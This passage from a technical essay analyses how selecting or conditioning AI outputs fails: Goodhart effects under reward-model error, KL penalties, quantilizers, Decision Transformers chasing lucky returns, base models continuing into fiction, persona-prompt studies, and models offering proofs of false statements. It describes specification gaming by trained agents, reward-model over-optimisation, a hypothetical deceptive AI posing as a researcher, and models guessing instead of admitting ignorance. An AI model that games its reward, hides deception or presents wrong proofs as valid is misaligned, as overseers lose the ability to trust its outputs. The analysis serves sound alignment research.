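A reader of the 2023 post objected that error and quality are unlikely to be independent. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. An expert's opinion of a research proposal usually reflects its merit, but not if the proposal contains extremely clever manipulation. The score means something different for such outputs, so the error isn't random noise added to quality.

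I think this objection is right, though a link between quality and error can make selection work better or worse. Thomas and Kwa themselves note that ambitious plans probably vary more in quality and are also harder to judge, while some very good outputs, such as formal proofs, are unusually easy to check. Selection can make the average output worse than random only if the errors are not independent of quality. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a judge who is unbiased at every level of quality but whose errors grow rapidly as outputs get worse. The highest scores then go to terrible outputs that happened to get a large error in their favor.

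Even when errors have light tails, selecting for higher scores can stop improving quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a judge who is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs but makes normally distributed errors about mediocre ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. An extremely high score then nearly always belongs to a mediocre output. The paper gives the limit of average quality as 0, but it is actually 1, the top of the mediocre range, because normal errors still favor the better outputs within that range.

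*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that quality and error are independent. When V and X are jointly normal, expected quality still changes by a fixed amount per point of score, but that amount is now Cov(V, U)/Var(U), which may be negative. For example, if quality has a standard deviation of 1, error has one of 3, and their correlation is −0.5, expected quality falls by about 0.07 points for each extra point of score. This would show up in ordinary outputs, where the score is just as misleading. The harm from heavy-tailed error may be harder to detect there, and it can be worse. The paper gives an example in which selecting for ever higher scores drives quality down to its minimum, not just back to its average.

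### Does a KL penalty help?

Developers use a KL penalty partly because they hope the reward is reliable near the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed. However high the target average reward and however small the allowed KL divergence from the base distribution, some distribution satisfies both.

The construction moves a small amount of probability, c/t, onto outputs with rewards above t, where c is a constant. This adds at least about c to the average reward, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, if the base model gets a reward above x with probability 1/x², raising the share of outputs with rewards above a million to one in 100,000 increases the average reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The other 99,999 outputs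 are distributed as before, so if quality is light-tailed, its average barely changes.

This also means that the formula for the optimal model has no solution, since its normalising constant Z is infinite for every β.

Kwa and colleagues find the opposite if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. The optimal model's average quality then grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

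They then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's text, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

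Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate as highly as possible. If Llama produced the best one they found just 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be 13.35 nats because the sequence is so improbable, but the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Heavy tails would have allowed a much larger rise for the same divergence.

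So these reward models were probably light-tailed, but that doesn't make them safe to optimise. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors. More importantly, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that optimising against small reward models eventually makes the outputs worse, which light-tailed errors independent of quality can't explain. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are dependent, although they say the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails. If they are right about dependence, tails were not the main problem for the reward models in use.

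The simplest way of selecting, best-of-n, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe failure that a KL penalty allows, provided that the tail is no heavier than exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. The average reward can then grow only as a power of log n. This bound limits the score but doesn't guarantee quality. If θ is below 1, the errors can still be subexponential, in which case Thomas and Kwa's theorem predicts that quality falls back to average under extreme selection. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the right amount of caution depends on both the distribution of scores among the candidates and the accuracy of the reward model. When the scores are informative, cautious methods miss some outstanding answers.

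### Quantilizers

If selection helps up to a point and then hurts, one could stop early. A quantilizer does this by sampling at random from the best-scoring fraction q of its base distribution, instead of taking the single best output. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 outputs is genuinely excellent and 1 in 1,000,000 is a fake that scores even higher. All other outputs are ordinary and score lower than both. The quantilizer's output then has these probabilities:

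| q | Improbability of the selection | Ordinary | Excellent | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 bits | 98.99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 bits | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17 bits | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The average score rises all the way down the table, but the best choice is about 1 in 10,000. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell where to stop. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until a failure that may be sudden.

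Best-of-n behaves similarly, but the transition is more gradual. The best of 10,000 outputs is excellent 63% of the time, ordinary 36% of the time and a fake 1% of the time. The best of a million is excellent 37% of the time, almost never ordinary and a fake 63% of the time.

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, as long as harm is never negative, because the quantilizer chooses no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If each fake does one unit of harm, the base distribution has an expected harm of one in a million. At q = 1 in 10,000, the bound is 1 in 100, which matches the table because the fakes have the highest scores. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same worst-case bound on expected harm gets a higher expected score.

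The bound is useful only if the base distribution is safe enough. In the example there are 100 excellent outputs for every fake, and no choice of q improves on that ratio. If one fake does more than 100 times as much harm as an excellent output does good, it would be better not to select.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out which assumptions the guarantee needs. It splits true performance into the explicit score and a hidden part that the score leaves out, and assumes that human demonstrations (the base distribution) do tolerably well on the hidden part. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily bad but has a limit on how good it can be, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it can be very good but its losses are limited, either imitation or full optimisation gives a better one. If it is unlimited in both directions, only imitation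 gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* adds that imitation is often best even in the first case, since halving q can double the hidden loss and the score must rise enough to compensate.

Carey's experiments gave mixed results. He gave agents a misleading score in each of three games. A car got credit for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for points even if it trapped the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise these scores did badly at the real task in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, so they could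 only approximate the distribution the theorems describe.

Quantilizing also assumes that high-scoring fakes are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that explores every state of its environment and then picks at random among those with an observed reward above a cutoff. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and 1% of states have a corrupt reward, a cutoff of 0.9 gives the lowest bound on the agent's regret. The agent loses little as long as only a small fraction of states are corrupt. Taylor's original version did poorly in repeated games, where a small risk at each step adds up. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later extended the method to sequences of decisions.

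### Luck

Even a perfectly accurate score can mislead. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that always yields 6 and a gamble that yields 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. We ask for a return of at least 8. Only the gamble can yield that much, so conditional on the return, the agent must have gambled, even if it gambles only once in a million times under the base distribution. An agent that acts on this inference gambles every time and gets 1 on average, whereas it would have got 6 if we had asked for 6.

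Filtering finished episodes would avoid this problem, because every episode kept for returning at least 8 did reach that score. But an agent acting in a new episode copies the choice and not the luck that came with it, so it may score lower.

Around 2021, researchers built many agents that were open to this mistake. The agents learned from records of past episodes to predict the next action, given the situation and the total reward that eventually followed. To get good behavior, one fed in a high return and let the agent take the action it predicted. The best-known example was the Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of neural network as language models. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) write the ideal version as

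π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s),

where β(a | s) is how often the recorded behavior takes action a in state s, and R is the requested return. This is Bayes' rule again, with actions in place of explanations.

They prove that the agent falls short of the requested return by at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, α is the probability of the requested return in the data, and H is the number of steps. If nothing is random, the agent achieves the requested return. But the bound grows with ε/α, so the more improbable the request, the less randomness it takes to make the guarantee worthless. For a request that only one episode in 1,000 meets, a 0.1% chance of an unusual result at each step is enough.

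Asking for less doesn't always help. In another of their examples, with numbers in place of their symbols, a good action wins 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the data, while a bad action wins 1% of the time and makes up the other 99%. The two actions account for equal shares of the wins, so an agent asked to win picks each one half the time. It wins 50% of its games, whereas always picking the good action would win 99%.

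Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested the problem in *You Can't Count on Luck*. Their first environment had a safe action that always returned 1 and two gambles with negative average returns. Each action appeared equally often in the data. One gamble returned 1 half the time but averaged −2.5, so an agent asked for a return of 1 chose that gamble a third of the time. The agent's average return was −0.17, and more data would not have changed this result.

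The second environment was Connect Four against an opponent that left the rightmost column unguarded 20% of the time. Much of the data came from a player that always used that column and sometimes won that way. The third was a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, with a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. Paster and colleagues compared a Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of actions, and with their own method, ESPER. The table shows average returns over three training runs, with the requested return tuned for the best result. The maximum return is 1 in every game.

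| Environment | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is doubtful. The paper's results table lists it as 0.8, but according to the text, the agent could not get above 0.2, a win rate of 60%. In 2048, as the theory predicts, the agent did no better when trained on all five million steps of data than on 5% of them.

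ESPER sorts past episodes into groups that reveal as little as possible about the random events, and replaces each episode's return with the average for its group. In the example with the safe 6, the gambles would form one group, with an average of 1, and the safe choices another, with an average of 6. The highest return one can ask for is then 6, and only the safe action gets it. So conditioning can work well if the condition depends only on things the agent controls.

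Repetition also exposes luck. Suppose one player in a million has a skill that always yields at least 8, and everyone else takes the one-in-ten gamble. After one success, lucky players outnumber skilled ones by 100,000 to one. After six successes in a row the two are about equally common, and after eight there are 100 skilled players for each lucky one. Lucky players become rarer because they have to win the gamble again each time, and Mrs Stewart's long record ruled out chance in the same way.

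### Returns that the data hardly contain

Requests for high returns can also fail in deterministic environments. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one in which the agent prefers the better first action only if asked for a return that occurs in fewer than one in 10^(H/2) episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode. With 20 steps, that is fewer than one in ten billion. Methods that learn the value of individual steps avoid this problem because they don't need complete successful episodes in their training data.

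They also ran simulations in which a point had to move to a goal in the middle of a plane. The training data came from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. When the reward grew steadily towards the goal, return-conditioned agents did well. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, successful episodes were so rare that these agents never achieved a positive return. Since the environment was deterministic, they failed because of a lack of examples, not because of luck.

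In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) asked simulated walking robots for an expert's return, which was often well above any in their training data. A simple network called RvS could follow requests up to about the best return in its data, but its performance often collapsed when the request was higher. On one set of low-quality data for a running robot, it scored −0.4 on a scale where an expert gets about 100. Nguyen and colleagues then gave more weight to the best episodes in training, and trained the network to stick to familiar actions when the requested return exceeded any in its data. These changes raised the score to 40.4, and the average across nine datasets from 64.6 to 76.5.

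The Decision Transformer was more robust, apparently because it could ignore the requested return, which it received as a separate token. When Nguyen and colleagues merged that token with the description of the robot's state, so that the network could no longer ignore it, performance fell quickly for requested returns beyond those in the data. A model may therefore respond sensibly to an impossible request only because it ignores the request.

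These were small agents in simple simulations, so their scores are not evidence of what current models can do. The method is still in use. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same reweighting of past behavior but sets a separate target for each of several objectives.

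## Fiction and parody

Fiction is the easiest of the rival explanations to supply, because its author doesn't have to convince anyone. People interested in AI alignment have made three arguments that a language model will tend to produce fiction when asked for something extraordinary. In all three, they treat the model as a pure text predictor.

### The April Fools textbook

Suppose a user gives a base model the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" and hopes to get the contents of the book. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this would also be a great title for an April Fools post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. Their argument runs as follows:

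1. A title and endorsements are only observations, and a joke can have them as easily as a real textbook can.
2. The model predicts text from the present, not from a future in which such a textbook might exist.
3. At present nobody can write the textbook, but plenty of people can write the joke.
4. So the joke is the more probable continuation.

The assumption about the present is the doubtful one. Hubinger and colleagues tested it informally by asking text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. But its answers were erratic, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it again when it was dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic midterm gains dated to years without midterms, and a report of snow in New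 York in July. Hubinger and colleagues are only weakly confident that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

They also think training could change this. If developers showed a model its training texts in chronological order, each text would come from the future relative to everything before it, so the model would routinely predict the future. However, the gaps between texts would be tiny, so the model might learn to predict a minute ahead but not a decade.

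The other example doesn't depend on dates. A user makes up a video for the model to continue, and the video subtly violates the laws of physics. The model might take it for a scene from an animated film. In the textbook example, a joke is the more likely explanation because real textbooks of that kind have a low prior probability. Real footage has a high prior probability, but real cameras almost never record impossible motion, so real footage is still an unlikely explanation for the video. An ordinary request can therefore also lead to fiction if the user makes a mistake in the prompt.

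Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a second AI to produce the video, though the model might then detect that AI's work and predict more of it. They also suggest using the second AI as a judge, so that the user would condition on its verdict that a picture contains a dog instead of supplying the picture. This prevents the user from accidentally introducing an inconsistency, but the user has to rely on the judge.

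### The limits of flattery

Early users of language models often got better answers if they described an expert and then put the question to that expert. Cleo Nardo calls this flattery in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a blog post from 2023. Nardo's example is Alice, a smart and honest assistant who sits in a library in Oxford with instant access to an online encyclopaedia. Nardo says flattery works because a smart and honest character on the internet is more likely to reply correctly.

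Some users went much further. Nardo describes a character called Jane, who has an IQ of 9000, a computer of unlimited power and perfect honesty, and argues that she will give worse answers than Alice:

1. Praise improves a model's answers only if characters who get that praise on the internet answer better than others.
2. No truthful writer would credit anyone with an IQ of 9000, so Jane is almost certainly fictional.
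3. Fictional geniuses often make stupid mistakes, because bad writers tell us that a character is clever without showing it, and because mistakes move the plot along.
4. Alice might be fictional too, but the model is less sure of it, so she makes fewer mistakes.

Nardo adds that Jane is more likely than Alice to invent a gadget but less likely to recite a correct blueprint for one.

Readers can easily accept that Jane is fictional. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 30,000 should score above 160 and one in a billion above 190. By 200 there should be no real person to describe, but a novelist can give a character any score. If the argument is right, the crossover from real to fictional geniuses should come at an IQ of 200 or below.

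The claim about stupid mistakes is weaker. Nardo's sample question is about the capital of France, and even a bad screenwriter would have the genius answer it correctly. A fictional character's answers come from the author, so they should be about as good as the author's own on ordinary facts and poor on questions the author couldn't answer.

Whether flattery backfires depends on how poorly fictional geniuses answer. Suppose a model gets 80% of some questions right with no description, while a really smart character would get 95% and a fictional genius 70%. If the model assigns Alice a 90% chance of being really smart, she gets 92.5%. If it assigns Jane only a 5% chance, she gets 71%, which is worse than the model does without the praise. But if fictional geniuses get 85% right, Jane gets 85.5%, so the praise still helps even though the model assigns a 95% chance that she is fictional.

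Nardo argues that telling the model a story is true does not work. An opening such as "Okay, the following story is super-duper definitely 100% true and factual" is itself part of the text, so a model that doubts the rest can doubt this too. Nardo borrows a phrase from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, that there is no "outside-text". Readers treat a book's preface or blurb as a reliable statement about the story, but a model has only one stream of text and need not take any of it as reliable.

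That is correct, but a byline, a date and a list of references in a prompt are still evidence of a real document if real documents have them more often than stories do. Nardo's sentence fails for a simpler reason. People who report facts seldom insist that their report is super-duper true, while jokers and storytellers quite often do, so the sentence probably makes fiction more likely.

### Notes from a prompt factory

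In *Alignment*, a forum post, Oleg Trott proposed that prompting alone could turn a very good language model into a safe AI. The prompt would tell the model to do what some chosen person would have wanted after careful thought. A commenter replied that a base model would continue the prompt with whatever text would follow it if it appeared on the internet, rather than carry out the instruction.

The commenter asked readers to imagine finding a web page today headed "Notes From a Prompt Factory". The text under that heading would be a story about an imaginary prompt factory, not notes from a real one. A more capable model is more likely to predict this and so to write the story.

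Someone asked whether this meant we could never trust a model trained on the internet, since some of the internet is made up. The commenter said no, because we know a lot about which kinds of text people fabricate. They seldom fabricate proofs that there are infinitely many primes, so a request for one should usually work. But nobody knows how to build a working fusion power plant, so any blueprints for one on the internet are fictional or wrong. The commenter thought the same goes for most things that nobody can currently do. If a base model did produce working blueprints, it would be failing at predicting the next piece of text.

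This argument assumes, like the April Fools example, that the model predicts pages from today. In that case, a better predictor has probabilities closer to the real frequencies. If nine in ten pages with a certain heading are stories, an ideal predictor writes a story nine times in ten. A weaker model may write stories less often, or more often because it misses the signs of a serious document. So a better model writes more fiction only where weaker models had underestimated how common it is.

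No genuine pages exist for the fusion plant, but even an ideal predictor should assign some probability to a working design, since an engineer could publish one tomorrow. If the model can write such a design, a judge who can recognise it could still find it among many samples. The argument is therefore about prompting, not the model's ability. The commenter also limited it to base models, and a later section covers the effects of further training.

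### Experiments with persona prompts

Nardo's argument is the easiest of the three to test. It predicts that a model's accuracy will rise with moderate praise and fall when the praise becomes unbelievable. Researchers have run many experiments with persona prompts, which tell a model who it is or whom to play.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) came closest to varying praise by degrees. It tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks involving facts, reasoning and mathematics. One set of personas went in six steps from an uneducated person to someone with a graduate education. Another went from broad to narrow expertise, such as mathematics, then real analysis, then the properties of the ceiling function. Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points with each step up in education and by 0.8 with each step up in specialisation.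 The graduate persona did not fit the trend, but a graduate education does little to suggest fiction.

Personas with relevant expertise did not significantly harm performance in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Irrelevant details were more harmful. Telling a model its name or favorite color could lower its score on a task by almost 30 points.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) got a less favorable result with six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but it miscounted the outcomes when the prompt gave it the persona of a mathematics expert.

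Hu and colleagues varied the length of the description, not how extravagant it was, so this result doesn't show the effect of too much praise. They suspect that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. On written tasks graded out of ten, expert personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and lowered scores for coding by the same amount. In two models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model R1, personas improved reasoning, coding and science whatever their expertise, so the presence of extra text seems to have mattered more than what it described.

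Praise may also have little room to improve a model's performance. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025), most models did about as well at mathematics when playing a strong student as with no persona, with differences of at most 5.6%, so they were apparently already doing well by default.

To play Jane making stupid mistakes, the model has to perform worse than it can. Most models in the same study lost accuracy when they played weak students, but OpenAI's o1 changed its style of reasoning without losing accuracy. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) found much the same in newer reasoning models, which kept solving problems coherently when told to play someone who couldn't. Explicit instructions to hold back worked on some of them but had no effect on OLMo-3-7B-Think.

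A model can also use its knowledge of weak students without performing like one. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of exam questions. When GPT-4.1 played a weak student, its score for identifying hard questions rose from 0.19 to 0.58 out of 1, although personas had little effect on most other measures. So the claim that a character's mistakes carry over to the model has some support for older models and much less for reasoning models. But a fictional genius is a subtler case, because the prompt never asks for mistakes.

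On open-ended questions, expert roles seem to change an answer's style more than its quality. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that they made answers sound more expert and better structured, but also less direct and harder to read. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compared answers to role-play requests from real conversation logs, with and without the persona. The personas added expert depth, but models also stated more unsupported details about the real world and followed strict instructions less well. This is rather like Jane's gadget without a correct blueprint. But these were ordinary roles, and a model playing an expert may simply elaborate more, without inferring that the expert is fictional.

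One older result seems to contradict the idea that fiction lowers accuracy, but it is poor evidence either way. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) gave school mathematics problems to Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models. Openers such as "You are highly intelligent" and "You are a professor of mathematics" had no consistent effect. Battle and Gollapudi then had each model search for its own best prompt, and Llama2-70B's top prompt was written like a captain's log from *Star Trek*. With it, the model scored 66% on the 50 questions used to choose the prompt, but only 52% on 50 others. With no opening instructions, it scored 60% on those other 50, a difference of just four questions.

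### A test of exaggerated praise

None of these experiments went beyond praise that a real person could deserve, and no published study seems to have done so. Nardo's main prediction is therefore untested, though the test would not be hard to run.

One would describe a character in one sentence and change only the IQ, from 100 through 130, 160, 200 and 1000 to 9000. The length of the description would barely change, which removes the complication in Hu and colleagues' results. Accuracy should rise at first, then start to fall at an IQ of around 200 or lower. It should fall most on hard questions that few novelists could answer, and hardly at all on easy ones such as the capital of France.

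Two comparisons would help isolate the cause. Since models are sensitive to irrelevant details, some prompts should mention the number 9000 in another role, such as a house number. Others should put a character with an IQ of 130 into a passage that obviously comes from a novel, to test fiction without exaggeration. Researchers should also measure the probability the model assigns to each passage coming from a novel, for example by having it complete a line that names the source. If accuracy falls but this probability doesn't rise, something other than fiction is responsible.

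The experiment should include both a base model and an assistant trained from it, because the argument is about base models and nearly all the studies above used assistants. It would also have to be large. Battle and Gollapudi used at most 100 answers per prompt, but distinguishing 70% accuracy from 68% takes about 8,400 if each prompt gets different questions, or fewer if the prompts share questions.

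### Adding more observations

Hubinger and colleagues don't expect fiction to be a severe problem in the long run, because a user can add observations that would rarely accompany fiction. For the textbook, they suggest conditioning on seeing the post on several days but not seeing it go up on April 1st. A user could also add detailed technical analysis by outsiders, coverage in reliable newspapers, and cryptographically signed statements from alignment researchers that the solution is valid.

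Some of these help much more than others. If 95% of such parodies appear on April 1st, ruling out that date removes that 95% but only one in 365 of the real textbooks. A parodist could misdate the post but would have little reason to, since the joke depends on the date.

Reviews and endorsements are weaker evidence because a story can contain them too. Suppose there are a million parodies and stories for every real textbook, and a favorable review is ten times as common with a real textbook as with a fictional one. If each further review were just as informative, six would make the odds even. But an author who has invented one review will readily invent another. If every review after the first is only twice as common with real textbooks, it takes 18 reviews in total. If the author is certain to keep adding them, no number of reviews will make the odds even.

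A cryptographic signature looks better, because a novelist can write that researchers signed a statement but can't produce a valid signature. Unfortunately, neither can the user who writes the prompt. Someone who makes up evidence for a prompt can generally write only what a novelist could also write. (The model may also infer that someone made up the whole prompt, which a later section discusses.)

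Invented evidence may sway current models too easily. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) measured how well models recognise false claims before and after reading fabricated evidence for them. In a hard setting, accuracy after the third round of evidence had fallen by 43.8% to 82.5% of its original level. GPT-5 was among the models whose judgements changed. These models were judging claims rather than continuing documents, but the result suggests that extra observations could lead an assistant to treat a claim as real whether or not it is.

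Developers, unlike users, can label the training texts. *gpt learning from smarter texts*, another forum post, proposes tagging every text with its source and publication date. A story from 1985 that begins "it was the year 2034" would carry the date 1985, so the model could learn to distinguish when a story is set from when it was published. One could then prompt the model with the tag of a Cambridge University Press textbook on fusion plant design. Such tags come close to the outside text that Nardo says is missing, because a story's author doesn't write them.

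Hubinger and colleagues similarly propose using dates and web addresses as tags. They add that developers should keep false tags out of training where possible, though users may put false ones in prompts. Tags can still be wrong, and even an accurate tag can't supply a working design that the press has never published. The model then has to extrapolate from textbooks on solved problems.

Technical content is probably the best evidence that a text is not fiction. A novel may mention a fusion plant, but it seldom includes two hundred pages of engineering calculations. If a prompt opens with several pages of competent technical work, a story is no longer a likely continuation. However, the user must be able to supply those pages, and they don't rule out error, because people who sincerely propose wrong designs also write competent pages.

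## Honest error and plausible wrong proofs

Someone who makes an honest error is trying to write a correct proof or a working design, so the text has the same kinds of definitions, lemmas and references as a correct one. This makes error harder to rule out than fiction. For famous open problems, error also has the highest prior probability of the alternatives to a correct solution, because so many people have sincerely believed they had the answer.

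### A base rate from P versus NP

Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of papers that try to settle whether P equals NP. By September 2016, *The P-versus-NP page* had 116 entries. Woeginger notes that experts have thoroughly checked and accepted only one of these papers, in which Mihalis Yannakakis shows that one approach to proving P = NP cannot work. The problem was still open in December 2026, so every attempt on the list to settle it had failed.

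We can tell that many of the papers are wrong without reading them, because they contradict one another. Of the first 39 entries, 18 conclude that P = NP, 17 that P ≠ NP, and two that the answer is undecidable or unprovable. The other two don't claim an answer.

Most of the authors seem to have been sincere. Frederic Gillet posted a fast algorithm in October 2013 and added a note the next month saying that it does not work. In 2005, Francesco Capasso changed "algorithm" to "heuristic" in the title of his paper ten days after posting it. Hubert Chen's entry, which reads like a joke, argues that if P equalled NP, competent computer scientists could have found the proof quickly, and since they haven't, P does not equal NP.

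From 2000 on, the list grew by about seven entries a year, and Lipton, in *in praise of pnp proofs* (2014), confirms that claimed proofs kept arriving at about that rate. He thinks they are worth reading anyway. Even if one of the 116 had been right, the success rate would be below 1%. But the rate stays that low only while a problem is open. Once somebody solves it, textbooks and lecture notes repeat the correct proof, so most documents that present a proof are right.

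The rate also depends on who is writing. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 others that had needed repairs, which it called normal for frontier mathematics. Nobody could have checked most of the proofs by then, but the record is still very different from that of Woeginger's list. If a prompt only names the problem, the model has to infer which kind of author's text it is continuing.

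A simple check can catch many sincere mistakes. Satisfiability, a well-known hard problem, has a special case called 2SAT that fast algorithms can solve. If an argument that satisfiability is hard would apply equally to 2SAT, the argument is wrong. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he is pretty sure this test has refuted every attempted proof of P ≠ NP he has seen. He advises readers to ignore the author's credentials, since judging by them has led to catastrophic mistakes. One could prompt a model for a paper that explains why its argument doesn't apply to 2SAT, but a mistaken author can also write a mistaken explanation, so the test works only if the reader carries it out.

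### The mistaken announcement

In the blog post *Conditioning Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn imagines prompting a very good predictor to simulate Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", who then does well on a set of research tasks. Alice could really be that researcher, a deceptive AI, or "Confused Alice", an overconfident human who sincerely believes she fits the description and happened to do well.

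Jermyn suggests making Confused Alice less likely by opening the prompt with 132 theorems and Alice's proofs of them. This shows real mathematical ability, but a user who can supply only known proofs can't show that Alice is much better than the best humans. Jermyn's next prompt therefore states that she has solved 47 open problems, and that three proof checkers and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. The user no longer sees the proofs and the confirmations could be false, so Jermyn would ask Alice for some of the proofs and check them himself.

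Jermyn would also allow a prompt in which newspapers report that a company has solved alignment. He fully agreed with a commenter who replied that such reports are observations about what people believe, and that the company may have made a mistake nobody in that world has noticed.

Honest people announce a solution whenever they believe they have one, whether or not they are right. The odds that an announced solution is correct therefore depend mainly on how often people really solve such a problem compared with how often they wrongly think they have. More newspaper coverage hardly changes these odds if every newspaper relies on the same announcement.

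A smaller case of this kind occurred in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found real solutions in existing papers that were unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

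Jermyn also proposes asking for a textbook on alignment from the year 4000, written in a world that banned research on AI capabilities in 2000 and spent 2% of its income on alignment. To catch mistakes, he would compare several textbooks sampled from slightly different worlds. This should expose mistakes that differ between textbooks, but the same predictor writes them all, so a mistake caused by its limits could appear in every one.

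### Three sources of a wrong proof

A model may write a wrong proof because it is imitating people who write wrong proofs. A pure text predictor that continues an amateur's paper on P versus NP should make an amateur's mistakes, even if it is capable of a correct argument. One can test for this by changing the signs of authorship and keeping the mathematics the same. The model is imitating if it proves a lemma correctly in a journal article but gets it wrong in an amateur's forum post.

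Or the model may be unable to do better. In that case, no sample will pass a reliable check, even among thousands drawn with many different prompts, and changing the supposed author will make no difference.

Training may also have rewarded guessing, as Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that a model will make some errors even if its training data contain none, because producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Later training and testing, they argue, sustain these errors because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 +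 c). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine.

A model that guesses because of its training should decline more often after training with such a penalty. It should also guess more than its base model, and it should often be able to find the flaw in its own proof when someone asks.

These causes can act together. Inability explains why a model has no correct proof, but not why it presents an incorrect one instead of admitting that it has none. It does this either because it can't recognise the flaw or because something makes it answer anyway.

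### Asking models to prove false statements

A false statement has no valid proof, so a model asked for one can only object, change the question without saying so, or write a proof that contains an error. This is the limiting case of an improbable request, because the probability of a genuine proof is zero.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested ten models this way. They collected problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5-mini turn each into a false but plausible statement, using the official solution as a guide. One problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) refined the statements and discarded the poor ones, which left 504. The researchers then asked GPT-5-mini three times whether each response had tried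 to prove the false statement, and took the majority answer, which matched human labels 95% of the time.

GPT-5 did best but still offered proofs of 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70%. Models that solved more of the original problems generally accepted fewer false statements, with a correlation of −0.62.

Petrov and colleagues also divided the 321 problems that call for a written proof by whether the model had solved the original version. Here are the results for six of the ten models:

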